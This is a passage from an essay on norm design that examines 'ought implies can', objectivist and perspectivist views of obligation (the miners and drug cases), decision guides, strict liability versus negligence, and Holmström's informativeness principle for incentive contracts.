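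On this account, someone who writes norms for people has a moral reason to make those norms usable, but other aims may outweigh that reason. The account does not apply to thermostats or simple robots, which have no moral ideals and suffer no unfairness. Their designers have a practical reason to give them only norms they can apply, since otherwise the devices will not reliably do what the designers want.

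Kühler (2015), in *Demanding the Impossible*, also treats "ought implies can" as a claim about when demands are fair or sensible. He rejects the view that "can" is part of the meaning of "ought" in the way that "unmarried" is part of the meaning of "bachelor". We understand impossible demands well enough to object to them, whereas nobody can make sense of a married bachelor.

Kühler takes more seriously a version based on P. F. Strawson's work on the sentence "The king of France is wise". France has no king, so in Strawson's view the sentence is neither true nor false. Similarly, "you ought to do this" might be neither true nor false if you can't do it. Kühler replies that this treats obligations too much like descriptions. A description is meant to fit the world, whereas a demand is meant to get somebody to make the world fit it, so the demand is not defective merely because the world will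 not change.

If Kühler is right, Sergot cannot rely on the meaning of "ought" to show that an outcome norm is meaningless for an agent. He has to show instead that the norm does not help the agent choose.

### Different senses of "ought", and inability that agents bring on themselves

The principle faces a further problem when agents are to blame for being unable to act. Bradley discusses a dialogue by Peter Vranas in which a student has promised to hand in a paper by 9 am but went to the cinema instead of writing it. At 8:57 the professor tells him that he should hand it in by nine. The student answers that he can't and therefore has no obligation to. This seems too easy a way to get out of his obligation.

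Bradley's solution is that the two of them use "ought" in different senses. In his view, a statement about what someone ought to do picks out the best of the possibilities under consideration, and which possibilities those are depends partly on the purpose of the conversation.

| Purpose of the conversation | Does "ought" imply "can"? | Ought the student to hand in the paper by nine? |
|---|---|---|
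| To express an ideal | no | yes |
| To decide what to do | yes | no |
| To praise or blame | yes, unless the agent is to blame for the inability | yes |

If the student had been in a coma for a month through no fault of his own, the professor could still say what would ideally have happened, but could not blame him. Bradley also uses the distinction to answer Howard-Snyder, arguing that objective consequentialism may be a correct account of what people ideally ought to do even if nobody can find the action with the best consequences.

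This argument supports the restriction more than the others considered here, because norms meant to guide agents use "ought" in the sense that implies "can". But Bradley describes deliberation in terms of what is possible as far as the people involved know. When *f1* is on its way to the door, crossing to the other room is still possible as far as it knows. So Bradley's account supports banning norms that an agent knows it cannot obey, but it does not rule out Sergot's recovery rule.

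Other philosophers deal with self-inflicted inability by attaching times to obligations. In an example of Kühler's, a speaker due to present a paper next week deliberately does not prepare it. According to Michael Zimmerman, the speaker can "remotely" present it as long as his own decisions could still lead to his doing so, and he has a corresponding "remote" obligation. He loses this ability once he has made the presentation impossible.

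Kühler thinks this stretches the word "can" too far, since by the same reasoning a three-year-old who will one day learn to drive can already "remotely" drive. He prefers to say that the speaker ought to prepare the paper now and present it next week. The professor could use the same approach by setting a deadline for a first draft. The student would then violate a norm while he could still obey it, and going to the cinema afterwards would not cancel the violation.

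Andrew Bassford suggests changing the principle to "ought implies can or could have". On this version, the student is still obliged to hand in the paper because he could have written it. Bradley objects that this does not cover duties that come with a role. An incompetent teacher ought to explain things clearly, even if he has never been able to.

### Do people think that duties survive inability?

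Psychologists and philosophers have also tested what non-philosophers think. *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (Buckwalter and Turri 2015) reports eight online experiments, with about 40 people reading each version of a story. In one story, Walter promises to pick up Brown from the airport, but a serious car accident leaves him physically unable to go. Participants chose among four statements, each saying whether Walter was obligated to go and whether he was able to. Of those who read this version, 80 per cent chose "obligated, but not able", and all of them agreed that he was literally unable to go.

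The other stories gave similar results. When a lifeguard could not reach two drowning swimmers because they were too far apart, 93 per cent said that she had a duty to rescue both. In another story, a man who has never had the use of his legs sees a girl drowning, and 95 per cent said that he ought to save her. The figure was also 95 per cent when no human could have swum fast enough. But when asked about blame, 97 per cent said that Walter was unable to pick up Brown and was not blameworthy. Buckwalter and Turri conclude that common sense rejects "ought implies can", though it may accept "blame implies can".

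Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, suspected that the answers merely summarised the stories. Walter first acquires an obligation and then becomes unable to fulfil it, so "obligated, but not able" describes the events in order. They gave the same story to 123 people and varied the wording of the answers.

| Wording | Obligated | Not obligated |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "obligated, but not able" or "not obligated, and not able" | 88% | 12% |
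| Reversed: "not able, but obligated" or "not able, and not obligated" | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| With reasons: "obligated, even if not able" or "not obligated, because not able" | 5% | 88% |

In a second study, Kurthy and colleagues asked people who had chosen the original "obligated, but not able" whether Walter was still under the obligation after he became unable to fulfil it. Of 31 people, 23 said no. The team then ran four more studies with clearer questions:

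| Story | Participants | Chose "not obligated" |
|---|---|---|
| Walter is in hospital after an accident | 127 | 99% |
| A paralysed playground worker sees broken glass | 86 | 86% |
| A lifeguard cannot reach both swimmers | 42 | 79% |
| A man is suddenly paralysed as a child drowns | 41 | 73% |

In the playground study, Kurthy and colleagues tested whether the words "because he is unable" nudged people towards "not obligated". Half the participants were not shown the reasons, and 84 per cent of them chose "not obligated", compared with 88 per cent of those who saw the reasons, so the wording made little difference.

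People who chose "obligated" often cited a different duty in their explanations. Some said the lifeguard should at least try to save both swimmers, or that the playground worker should warn the children. Others took the man's paralysis to be fear he could overcome. But a few clearly thought the duty to save the child remained even though he could not move.

These results show that Buckwalter and Turri's findings about Walter depend heavily on how the question is asked. They do not fully explain the answers about the man who has never had the use of his legs, because he did not lose the ability to save the girl partway through the story. Kurthy and colleagues tested only the version with sudden paralysis. Both teams told participants that the action was impossible, so neither tested cases like the two buttons, where the agent can do the right thing but does not know what it is.

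Kurthy and colleagues describe an experiment in which Vladimir Chituc and colleagues tested whether people think someone still ought to do something after making themselves unable to do it. In one story, Adams promises to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away, but decides he doesn't want to go and stays at home until 11:45. Participants rated, from −50 to 50, whether it was still true at 11:45 that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon, and 60 per cent gave a rating above zero. In a second story about self-inflicted inability, 50 per cent did. When the inability was not the person's fault, as when a car broke down unexpectedly, most answers were consistent with "ought implies can".

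If the meaning of "ought" included "can", the principle should hold for Adams too. Kurthy and colleagues suggest that participants may have misunderstood the story, since it is strange to make yourself unable to meet a friend without telling him. They add that ability might be a normal part of how people think about obligation without being part of the definition of "ought", in which case Adams could be an exception.

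Bradley's account also fits the results. People who had blame in mind would say that Adams still ought to meet Brown, and people who were thinking about what he should do at 11:45 would deny it. But this explanation would fit almost any division of opinion. To test it, an experimenter would have to tell some participants that Adams is asking for advice and others that Brown is complaining about him, and compare their answers.

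## Does what an agent ought to do depend on its evidence?

Philosophers also disagree about cases like the two buttons, where the agent lacks knowledge rather than ability. *Objectivists* hold that what an agent ought to do depends on the facts, including facts it cannot know. *Perspectivists* hold that it depends on the agent's epistemic position, which may mean its evidence, its justified beliefs or what it knows.

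Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, begins with a doctor whose patient will die without prompt treatment. The doctor's evidence suggests that treatment A will cure him and treatment B will kill him, but the reverse is true. Objectivists say that she ought to give B, and perspectivists say that she ought to give A. Fox (2019), in *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, finds both answers appealing and doubts that intuition can decide between them. According to Zimmerman, in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, W. D. Ross proposed an objective view of obligation in one book and repudiated it in a later one.

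If perspectivists are right, a norm that depends on facts an agent cannot learn may misdescribe what that agent ought to do, which would support the perception part of Sergot's restriction. On the objectivist view, such a norm may be correct, but objectivists still have to explain how the agent could use it.

### A sensible choice that is never the best

In an example of Frank Jackson's, which Fred Feldman retells, Dr Jill can give her patient John one of three drugs, A, B or C. She knows that B would improve his condition without curing him. Either A or C would cure him and the other would kill him, but she cannot tell which.

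Suppose a cure is worth 100, an improvement 80 and death 0, and A and C are equally likely to be the cure. Then B is worth 80, while A and C each have an expected value of 50. It seems clear that Jill should give B, even though she knows one of the other drugs would be better.

The miners case has the same structure. *Objective Morality, Subjective Morality and the Explanatory Question* (Dorsey 2012) quotes a version by Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane. Ten miners are either all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and flood water is approaching. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If they block one, all the water will go into the other. If they block neither, the water will divide between the shafts and drown only the miner lowest down.

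| Choice | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if the miners are in B | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Blocking neither shaft is the sensible choice. But whichever shaft the miners are in, blocking it would save all ten, so the rescuers know that their choice is not in fact the best one.

Better evidence could change what is sensible. If the chance that the miners are in A is *p*, blocking A saves 10*p* miners on average, which is more than nine only when *p* is above 0.9. Given the values above, Jill should risk drug A only if she is more than 80 per cent sure that it is the cure.

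"Block neither shaft" is a uniform rule, so the rescuers can follow it without knowing where the miners are. But it is second best in every state, unlike the third button that was safe in both states. Pacuit and colleagues count an action as a knowledge-based obligation only if the agent knows it is best, so the rescuers have no such obligation to block neither shaft.

Objectivists say that Jill ought to give whichever drug is the cure and that the rescuers ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in. Perspectivists say that Jill ought to give drug B and that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft.

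### Can objectivists explain the sensible choice?

Dorsey sets out an argument against objectivism based on such cases. A morally conscientious person would not do something she knows to be wrong, and she would block neither shaft. But if objectivists are right, she knows that blocking neither is wrong. So objectivists must be mistaken about what wrongness is.

Objectivists can reply that conscientious people sometimes knowingly do wrong. Dorsey quotes Krister Bykvist, who argues that a moral agent should also care how wrong an action is. Blocking neither shaft saves one miner fewer than the best choice, while blocking the wrong shaft saves ten fewer. A conscientious rescuer could accept the smaller wrong to avoid an even chance of the much greater one.

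Graham's *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* defends objectivism against other objections. In his example, Chen can flip a light switch to help Gomez look for her wallet. Chen has no way of knowing that the switch will set off a bomb and kill twenty people. Many people would say she does nothing wrong by flipping it. An objectivist can answer that she does wrong but is not to blame, like someone who takes a stranger's identical jacket from a cloakroom by mistake. Chen would even deserve blame for not flipping the switch, since all her evidence suggests that it would only help Gomez.

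Graham also considers the objection that a true moral theory must guide people in every situation, which objective theories cannot do. He asks who must be able to use the theory, and how. A theory can be true even if small children, or adults who always make mistakes in logic, cannot apply it. It also does not have to settle every choice, such as whether Graham should have orange or apple juice with his breakfast, to be plausible.

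He then argues that objective theories can guide people who are uncertain. In his example, Lopez knows that pressing a button has an even chance of producing more utility than doing nothing, and otherwise makes no difference. If she comes to believe that she ought to maximise utility, she can use that belief to decide to press the button.

Harder choices require a theory of how to choose under uncertainty. Suppose a selfish person comes to believe that her well-being consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain. She can estimate how well off each option might make her and use a theory of rational choice to compare the risks. Graham says that she has used an objective theory of well-being, and that a conscientious person can use an objective moral theory in the same way. Someone might object that she also needed the theory of choice. Graham replies that people also need deductive reasoning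 to apply a perspectivist theory, so needing help from reasoning can't make a theory unusable.

This reply works for theories that specify how good or bad each outcome is, but not for every outcome norm. Dorsey discusses Allan Gibbard's example of a bet that pays $1,000 if a coin lands heads and costs $800 if it lands tails. To decide whether to bet, someone who knows how the coin will land needs to know only that more money is better than less, but someone who doesn't know has to compare the gain with the loss, and should probably refuse if losing $800 would leave her destitute.

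The rescuers need similar information. Suppose their only norm is "block the shaft the miners are in", and they try to make compliance as likely as possible. They will pick a shaft at random, because guessing gives them an even chance of complying, while blocking neither shaft is certain to violate the norm. But guessing saves five miners on average, and blocking neither would save nine. The rescuers make the worse choice because the norm does not rank violations by how bad they are.

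Graham calls his defence of objectivism qualified. He thinks none of the arguments against it is conclusive, but allows that one of them may succeed.

### Advice from someone who knows more

Objectivists also appeal to advice. Suppose a bystander hears the miners knocking in shaft A and tells the rescuers, "You ought to block A." Fox summarises an argument by Graham that advice can be true even when it is based on facts outside the listener's evidence. This suggests that what the listener ought to do depends on those facts.

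A perspectivist can answer that the advice gives the rescuers new evidence, and that they ought to block A once they have heard it. But this does not explain the disagreement in a conversation from *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026), where the person deciding concludes that she ought to block neither shaft and an adviser replies, "No, you ought to block shaft A." If her conclusion was correct on her evidence, it is unclear what the adviser is denying.

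The adviser in this conversation doesn't know where the miners are either. He knows that unless somebody blocks shaft A, it will soon collapse and send water into shaft B, drowning anyone there. Blocking A would delay the collapse, and the water would divide evenly. He is right to correct her, but someone who also knew where the miners were might correct him too. The example is therefore a problem for perspectivists who consider only the agent's present evidence, but it does not show that "ought" refers to what is in fact best.

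Perspectivists disagree about which evidence matters. Michael Zimmerman holds that an agent ought to choose the option with the most "prospective value", which depends on the agent's present evidence. Kiesewetter objects in *What Kind of Perspectivism?* (2018) that present evidence is the wrong evidence to use, and that Zimmerman's view commits him to an implausible account of advice from people who know more.

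Advice also has to be specific enough. If the rescuers objectively ought to block A, standard deontic logic implies that they ought to block a shaft, and the same follows if they ought to block B. So they would know that they objectively ought to block a shaft, even though trying to block one would be reckless.

The blog post *monotonicity and inadvisable oughts* (2020) rejects this conclusion. Whether the rescuers objectively ought to block a shaft depends on which one they would block. A well-meaning adviser who knew they would choose the wrong one would not tell them to block a shaft. Someone writing a norm should be equally careful, because "block a shaft" follows logically from a correct instruction but could lead the rescuers to drown all ten miners.

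### Must agents be able to act for the right reasons?

Some perspectivists argue that reasons must be able to guide the agent. The guidance argument for "ought implies can" concerned whether an agent can do what it ought to do. This argument concerns whether the agent can do it *for the right reasons*. Way and Whiting (2016), in *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance*, reconstruct it in three steps:

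1. If an agent ought to do something, it is able to do it for the reasons that make this the case.
2. If it is able to act for those reasons, they fall within its perspective.
3. So if an agent ought to do something, the reasons that make this the case fall within its perspective.

Way and Whiting object that "able" has two meanings. A tennis player on a plane, with her racket in the hold, has the *general ability* to serve, because she could do so in many other circumstances, but she lacks the *specific ability* to serve then.

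The rescuers have the general ability to block a shaft because the miners are in it, since they would do so if they knew where the miners were. Objectivists can accept that "ought" requires this general ability. But the rescuers can have it even when the miners' location is outside their current perspective, so the second step of the argument for perspectivism fails if "ability" means general ability. The argument needs specific ability in both steps.

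Errol Lord defends the first step by arguing that an agent ought to do something only if it can do so in a way that deserves credit, and that deserving credit requires acting for the right reasons. For example, a doctor who gives a life-saving drug only to make room in her pockets does what she ought to do but deserves no credit for it.

Way and Whiting answer with a case in which a doctor has two drugs. She knows that drug A would cure her patient and that drug B would only relieve the patient's suffering. She is unable to give A, but she doesn't know this, and her evidence suggests that she can. She gives B to relieve the suffering. Lord's argument requires the principle that "ought implies can". By that principle she has no obligation to give A, so it seems that she ought to give B. But she deserves no credit for giving it, because as far as she can tell, she is letting a patient die whom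 she could save.

Lord could say that the doctor ought to *try* to give A, but Way and Whiting reply that she may be unable even to try, just as a loving parent may be unable to try to kill her children. They add a version of the case with numbers for anyone who says that the expected value of trying gives the doctor a reason to try.

| Attempt | Value if it succeeds | Chance of success, given what she knows | Expected value |
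|---|---|---|---|
| Give A | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Give B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

On these figures she ought to try to give B. Way and Whiting say that this would still be callous, because she reasonably, though falsely, believes that she can give A. That is debatable, since a 30 per cent chance of failing to help the patient at all seems a good reason to choose B. The version in which she cannot even try is more convincing because it does not depend on the figures.

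Way and Whiting do not claim to have shown that objectivism is true. Their distinction also leaves the practical problem unsolved, because the rescuers' general ability to respond to the miners' location does not help them while they don't know where the miners are.

### Fox's argument from a weaker premise

Fox accepts that some arguments from guidance ask too much of objectivists. He assumes only that a moral theory can sometimes guide a person correctly. He argues that if objectivism were true, a moral theory would never guide anyone correctly, even people who knew all the relevant facts.

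On Fox's account, being guided by a theory requires more than doing what it recommends. Someone might repay a loan because she promised to, and believe that promises matter because God commands people to keep them. Kant's theory also requires her to repay the loan, but it has not guided her. To be guided by it, she would have to believe that her promise is a decisive reason to repay, and believe this for the reason Kant's theory gives.

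Fox argues that objectivists cannot allow anyone to meet this condition:

1. Objectivists about action should also be objectivists about belief, and hold that whether a person may believe something depends only on whether it is true.
2. In that case, evidence makes no difference to what a person may believe, so the only reason to believe a claim is that it is true.
3. Nobody can believe a moral claim for the reason that it is true. People rely on evidence, on what others tell them or on what seems obvious, and they arrive at false moral beliefs in the same ways.
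4. So nobody can believe a moral claim for the right reason, and no moral theory can guide anyone correctly.

Graham asks who must be able to use a theory, and how, but these questions are weaker objections to this argument because Fox defines guidance and requires it only sometimes. Objectivists can reply better by rejecting the first step and holding that what an agent ought to do depends on the facts, while what it ought to believe depends on its evidence.

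Fox points out that this combination has an awkward result for a doctor with misleading evidence. She ought to believe that she ought to give treatment A, but she ought not to intend to give it, so she is irrational if she meets both requirements. Objectivists may accept this result, since the alternative is worse. They would otherwise have to say that rescuers who can see the miners in shaft A still cannot be guided by a theory that requires saving them.

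Fox's argument also depends on his strict account of guidance. Lopez uses utilitarianism to decide to press the button, whether or not she believes it for the right reason.

### One ought or two?

If "ought" has an objective and a subjective sense, both sides may be right. In Dorsey's example, a murderer frames Dave so convincingly that the evidence strongly supports punishing him. Punishing Dave is wrong in the objective sense but right in the subjective sense. If the people who punished him later learned the truth, they would say that they had done the wrong thing, though they had made the right decision on the evidence and deserved no blame.

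Graham objects that a conscientious person who is deciding what to do asks only one question. Fox adds that someone who knows what she ought to do in each sense may still wonder what she ought to do, all things considered. But the rescuers do not seem to have this problem. They know that blocking neither shaft is subjectively right and objectively wrong, and they can still decide, because they cannot use the objective ought to pick a shaft to block. A perspectivist would conclude that the subjective ought is what matters when people decide.

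The two senses may also be connected. One common view is that an agent subjectively ought to do whatever would be objectively right if its beliefs were true. Dorsey argues against this with another example based on Gibbard's. A driver who is late for a meeting approaches a crossing and believes that no pedestrian is coming. If that belief were true, it would be objectively right to keep her speed, but because she isn't sure, she should obviously slow down.

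Dorsey suggests weighting each objective reason by how strongly the agent believes it applies. If the driver's confidence that a pedestrian is coming is 0.3, and the reason to slow down for one has a weight of 0.8, her subjective reason to slow down has a weight of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Her confidence that the road is clear is 0.7, but avoiding a delay has a weight of 0.2, so her subjective reason to keep her speed has a weight of 0.14.

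By the same method, the rescuers should block neither shaft. Dorsey gives saving all ten miners a weight of 1 and saving nine a weight of 0.9. With even odds, the reason to block either shaft has a strength of 0.5. Even if the rescuers are only 90 per cent confident that blocking neither will kill just one miner, the reason to block neither has a strength of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Dorsey does not adjust the weights of reasons to fit the agent's own moral beliefs. John Wilkes Booth may have been sure that avenging the South was an overwhelming reason to kill Abraham Lincoln, but Dorsey denies that this belief gave him even a subjective moral reason to do it.

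Factual beliefs can be unreasonable too. Suppose a rescuer feels certain, on a hunch, that the miners are in shaft A. If the subjective ought depends on his beliefs, he subjectively ought to block A. Some philosophers therefore add a third, "warranted" ought, which depends on what an agent has good grounds to believe. By that standard, he still ought to block neither shaft.

### Does a usable rule rescue an unusable standard?

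Another approach, like Väyrynen's, distinguishes explaining why acts are right from helping people find right acts. R. Eugene Bales used this distinction to defend utilitarianism. The difficulty of calculating consequences counts against utilitarianism as a *decision procedure*, but utilitarianism might still be the correct *criterion of rightness*.

Smith's *Making Morality Work* develops this approach into a theory with two levels. The top level is an account of what makes actions right, and the lower level is a set of "decision guides" that people can use. A review of the book calls this the hybrid response. It contrasts with the austere response, which is to keep the standard and attribute any difficulty in using it to the agents' deficiencies.

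In a later paper, Smith ranks the decision guides. In simple cases, the subjectively right act is the one recommended by the highest-ranked guide that the agent can use and that suits the moral theory. Her examples of possible guides would give the rescuers different advice:

| Decision guide | What the rescuers should do | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|
| Do what is most likely to be objectively right | Block either shaft | 5 |
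| Do what will maximise expected value | Block neither shaft | 9 |
| Do what your predecessor did in similar circumstances | Depends on the predecessor | Unknown |

The guides can rescue the standard only if they are ranked well, and their ranking depends on the content of the standard. A standard that requires only blocking the shaft the miners are in supports the guide that leads the rescuers to guess. A standard that assigns value to each life saved supports maximising expected value.

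Even a good guide may be hard to use. Feldman argues that utilitarians who worry about impracticality should not turn to expected utility. The rescuers have three options and two possible locations, but many real choices have far more options and possible results, and no obvious probabilities. In such cases, agents may have to use a simpler guide, such as copying a predecessor, that is much less closely connected to the standard.

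Decision guides help with uncertainty, but not with mistakes that agents do not suspect. A rescuer who is wrongly certain that the miners are in A will block A if she maximises expected value, and all ten will drown. According to the review, Smith prefers the austere response to the problem of error.

Clarke-Doane (2021), in *From Non-Usability to Non-Factualism*, raises a more general objection. He says Smith's theory is not quite universally usable, and argues that no moral theory can be, because even someone who knew all the facts about what she ought to do would still have to decide what to do. If he is right, perspectivists face this problem as much as objectivists do.

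A guide preserves the standard rather than replacing it only if the agent can reason from the standard, as the cook could from a norm about bacteria. Rescuers who understand that the aim is to save lives can work out that they should block neither shaft, and can change their minds if they hear knocking from shaft A. The standard still guides them indirectly, because they derive their rule from it.

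A simple flood-control device that can only carry out the rule "block neither shaft" follows that rule in place of the standard. If somebody installs a microphone that locates the miners, the device will keep letting one of them drown until the designer changes the rule.

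## Can penalties for outcomes an agent does not fully control change its behaviour?

People and firms, unlike a simple flood-control device, respond to the consequences they expect to face for their choices, so an authority can penalise a bad result and leave them to work out how to avoid it. If this works even when they cannot foresee the result or be sure of preventing it, Sergot's restriction is false as a claim about which norms are effective.

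### Laws that demand the impossible

Lawyers have their own version of the restriction. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller describes Rex, an inept king who fails to make law in eight ways. The sixth, in the words of the blog post *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008), is to enact rules "that require conduct beyond the powers of the affected party". Others are to keep the rules secret and to apply them retroactively. People can try as hard as they like to obey such rules and still break them.

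Strict liability seems to have the same defect. Gardner (2014) explains in *Some Rule-of-Law Anxieties about Strict Liability in Private Law* that it applies however hard people tried to avoid doing something, and even if they could not have known they were doing it. Fuller objected that strict liability commands the impossible, which Gardner thinks was a slip. A blasting company whose explosion kills somebody could have bought less dynamite. A driver ticketed because somebody put up a "no parking" sign in her absence could have parked in another street. Both could have avoided liability, but at the crucial time neither could make sure of avoiding it. The two drivers on the single-lane road had the same difficulty.

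Fuller also suggested a more favourable reading, in which strict liability is a kind of tax on an activity. The law lets the company blast on condition that it pays for any damage, whether or not it was careless. Lawmakers then have to define clearly which activities carry this extra charge. Fuller says elsewhere in the book that people are not generally liable for accidental injuries, unless they start an enterprise whose foreseeable risks they can count as an actuarial cost. For example, if one blast in fifty breaks a £200 window, the company can add £4 to the cost of every blast without knowing which one will do the damage.

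On this reading, strict liability comes close to meeting Sergot's restriction. The company cannot tell whether the next blast will break a window, but it knows it is in the blasting business and can leave. Gardner points out that this way of avoiding liability is useful only if the activity is specific, since people can hardly stay out of business altogether.

Gardner also finds strict liability easier to tolerate in private law than in criminal law. A criminal court can acquit a careful defendant without sending anyone else to prison. But if a civil court decides that the company need not pay for the window, the neighbour, who usually had even less control over the blast, has to pay.

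### When does a penalty make care worthwhile?

Suppose a garage owner has an underground fuel tank that might leak into a neighbour's well. The law forbids such leaks, but the owner cannot see or smell them. The tank has a 10% chance of leaking each year, which a yearly service costing £3,000 lowers to 4%. Assume that an inspector finds every leak and that the owner wants only to keep her average costs down.

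| Penalty for a leak | Expected penalty without the service | Expected penalty with the service | Saving | Does she pay 3 for the service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4 | 6 | yes |
| 50 | 5 | 2 | 3 | either choice costs the same |
| 40 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | no |

In general, if care costs *c* and lowers the chance of the outcome from *p*₀ to *p*₁, a penalty *D* makes care worthwhile when:

> (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *D* > *c*

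Increasing the penalty does not change an agent's behaviour if the agent has no influence over the outcome. If the service left the chance of a leak at 0.10, it would save the owner nothing, and she would not pay for it whether the penalty was 100 or a million.

Whether the penalty reduces leaks depends on both what the service does and what the owner believes it does. If she wrongly thinks it is useless, she will skip it whatever the penalty. If she thinks it lowers the chance of a leak only from 0.10 to 0.09, she will buy it only if the penalty is more than 300. She might also buy a useless service because she thinks it works, and then the penalty changes her behaviour without preventing any leaks. The penalty can therefore reduce leaks by making her more careful only if she has some influence over their probability and believes she does.

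A penalty can change a tank owner's behaviour even if she can't fully control or see the outcome. Her tank will leak one year in ten without the service and one year in twenty-five with it. A norm against leaks, like one against fatal shots, fails Sergot's "absence of moral luck" condition, but a penalty of 100 still leads her to have the tank serviced, which lowers the chance of a leak by 60 per cent.

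The model applies only to agents that can connect the penalty with the service. A valve that opens and closes at fixed pressures will not respond to a penalty, though its designer might.

### Strict liability and negligence

The law could instead require the owner to have the tank serviced. Under a *negligence* rule, people are liable for harm only if they failed to take due care. This rule is closer to what Sergot recommends, because the owner knows whether she has arranged the service and can be sure of avoiding liability by arranging it.

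Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) distinguishes how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Strict liability and negligence rules can both induce the right level of care, but only strict liability makes people consider the remaining risk when they decide how much of a dangerous activity to do.

Suppose a leak does 100 of damage and the owner has to compensate the neighbour whenever she is liable. Under either rule she pays for the service, because skipping it would cost her 10 a year on average. But owning a tank costs her different amounts:

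| | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Service | 3 | 3 |
| Expected compensation | 4 | 0 |
| Total cost of a well-kept tank | 7 | 3 |
| Does she keep a tank worth 5 to her? | no | yes |

Keeping a tank worth 5 does more harm than good, since the service and the expected damage to the well add up to 7. Under negligence she keeps it anyway, because the neighbour bears 4 of that. Strict liability could change her decision even if the service were useless. The tank would then cost her 10 a year on average, so she would give it up if she valued it at less than that.

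Shavell gives the example of driving. Under a negligence rule, drivers who take due care are not liable for the pedestrians they hit, so they might go for a drive on a whim, although every extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. A court applying that rule could correct this only by judging whether each trip was worth making. Under strict liability, drivers make that judgement themselves, because they are liable for the harm even if they take due care.

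A strong argument for outcome norms is that a penalty for an outcome gives the agent a reason to consider everything it could do to make that outcome less likely, whereas a rule about actions affects only the actions its author thought to include.

Strict liability can influence even people who know nothing about the risk. Shavell considers restaurants whose food occasionally poisons someone despite sensible precautions. Under negligence, the restaurants are not liable for these cases and their prices leave out the cost of the harm, so customers who underestimate the danger eat out too often. Under strict liability, the restaurants have to compensate the victims and raise their prices accordingly. Customers then buy the right number of meals, whatever they believe about the risk. The exception is harm that money cannot compensate for, such as death.

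Strict liability isn't always better than negligence, because victims also make choices. Suppose drivers are strictly liable except when the pedestrian was careless. A careful pedestrian then bears none of the losses and has no reason to walk less. Under negligence, pedestrians walk the right amount but drivers drive too much. Shavell proves that no liability rule based only on the parties' levels of care and the harm done can get both decisions right, because drivers and pedestrians would each have to bear the whole loss. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whose activity it is more important to reduce.

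His comparison also assumes, for simplicity, that nobody minds risk, that the legal system costs nothing to run, and that courts can easily tell whether somebody took due care.

The legal scholar Stephen Smith worries that strict duties encourage people to be too careful. Someone with a strict duty not to trespass, for example, might never leave home. Gardner replies that such a duty requires people only not to trespass, and that any legal duty can provoke an overreaction. In the model, whether people take too much care seems to depend largely on the size of the penalty. Suppose the garage owner could spend another 5 to remove the last 0.04 chance of a leak. With a penalty of 100, equal to the damage, this would reduce her expected penalty by only 4, so she would sensibly decline. With a penalty of 1,000, it would reduce her expected penalty by 40, so she would spend 5 to prevent damage averaging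 4.

Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, criticises courts for generally refusing to impose strict liability on common dangerous activities. His argument about activity levels applies to these too, since people can do too much of a common activity as easily as an uncommon one. But Gardner's point about specific activities counts against extending strict liability to them. The more common an activity is, the harder it is to avoid liability by abstaining, and the less the law can reassure people who want to be certain of avoiding it.

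### Judging managers by things they do not control

Employers face a similar choice when they decide what to pay people for. Under the *controllability principle*, a traditional rule in accounting, firms should judge managers only on results the managers control. This seems fair and resembles Sergot's restriction, but firms that followed it literally would ignore information that could help them reward managers for their own work.

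In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmström studied cases where an agent's private actions affect how likely various outcomes are, as in insurance and employment. He worked out when an employer can improve a contract by using information besides the final result. His answer, now known as the *informativeness principle*, is that a contract should include every signal that is informative about the agent's effort, even if the agent does not control it.

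For example, suppose a manager runs an ice-cream kiosk and the owner cannot see how hard she works or how much demand there is in town. Demand is equally likely to be high, fair or low. The owner also has a second kiosk across town, where demand is always the same and the manager always works hard.

| Demand | First kiosk if its manager works hard | First kiosk if she takes it easy | Second kiosk |
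|---|---|---|---|
| high | meets target | meets target | meets target |
| fair | meets target | misses target | meets target |
| low | misses target | misses target | misses target |

Suppose working hard costs the manager the equivalent of £100 a month in effort. If the owner cuts her pay by £360 whenever she misses her target, hard work lowers the chance of a cut from two thirds to one third. This saves her £120 a month on average, so she works hard. But she still loses £360 in every month of low demand. If she dislikes risk, the owner has to raise her salary by more than the £120 she loses on average, or she will look for another job.

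The owner can do better by cutting the worker's pay only when she misses her target and the second kiosk meets its own. Under this rule, she takes a pay cut one month in three if she takes it easy, and never if she works hard. Working hard therefore still saves her £120 on average, but low demand no longer costs her money when she does.

The manager has no influence over the second kiosk, but when her own kiosk misses its target, the second kiosk's sales are evidence of how hard she worked. If she worked hard, demand must have been low, so the second kiosk must have missed too. If she did not work hard, demand was either fair or low, and the second kiosk has an even chance of having met its target. In 1988, Rick Antle and Joel Demski called this kind of connection "conditional controllability".

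If the manager did not mind risk, the second kiosk would add nothing, because the owner could raise her salary by £120 and penalise every missed target. Basing her pay on something unrelated to both her effort and demand, such as a lottery draw, would only add risk. The controllability principle correctly rules out using the lottery, but it also rules out using the second kiosk, which is useful when the manager dislikes risk.

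Judging managers by relative performance also creates new problems. If both managers put in little effort, they miss their targets in the same months and neither loses any pay, so each has no reason to work hard as long as she expects the other not to. A manager could also avoid a pay cut by sabotaging the other kiosk.

Holmström's original analysis assumes that it is enough to check whether the agent would gain from small changes in effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) drops this assumption and gives a new condition for a signal to be valuable, which also accounts for larger changes. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how he moved from a narrow focus on pay for performance to broader models, in which employees have several tasks and firms also use non-financial incentives. A manager who loses pay for low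 sales might neglect the cleaning, for instance, so a large penalty can be a poor choice even when it is based on an informative signal.

### Does the norm guide the agent, or only its price?

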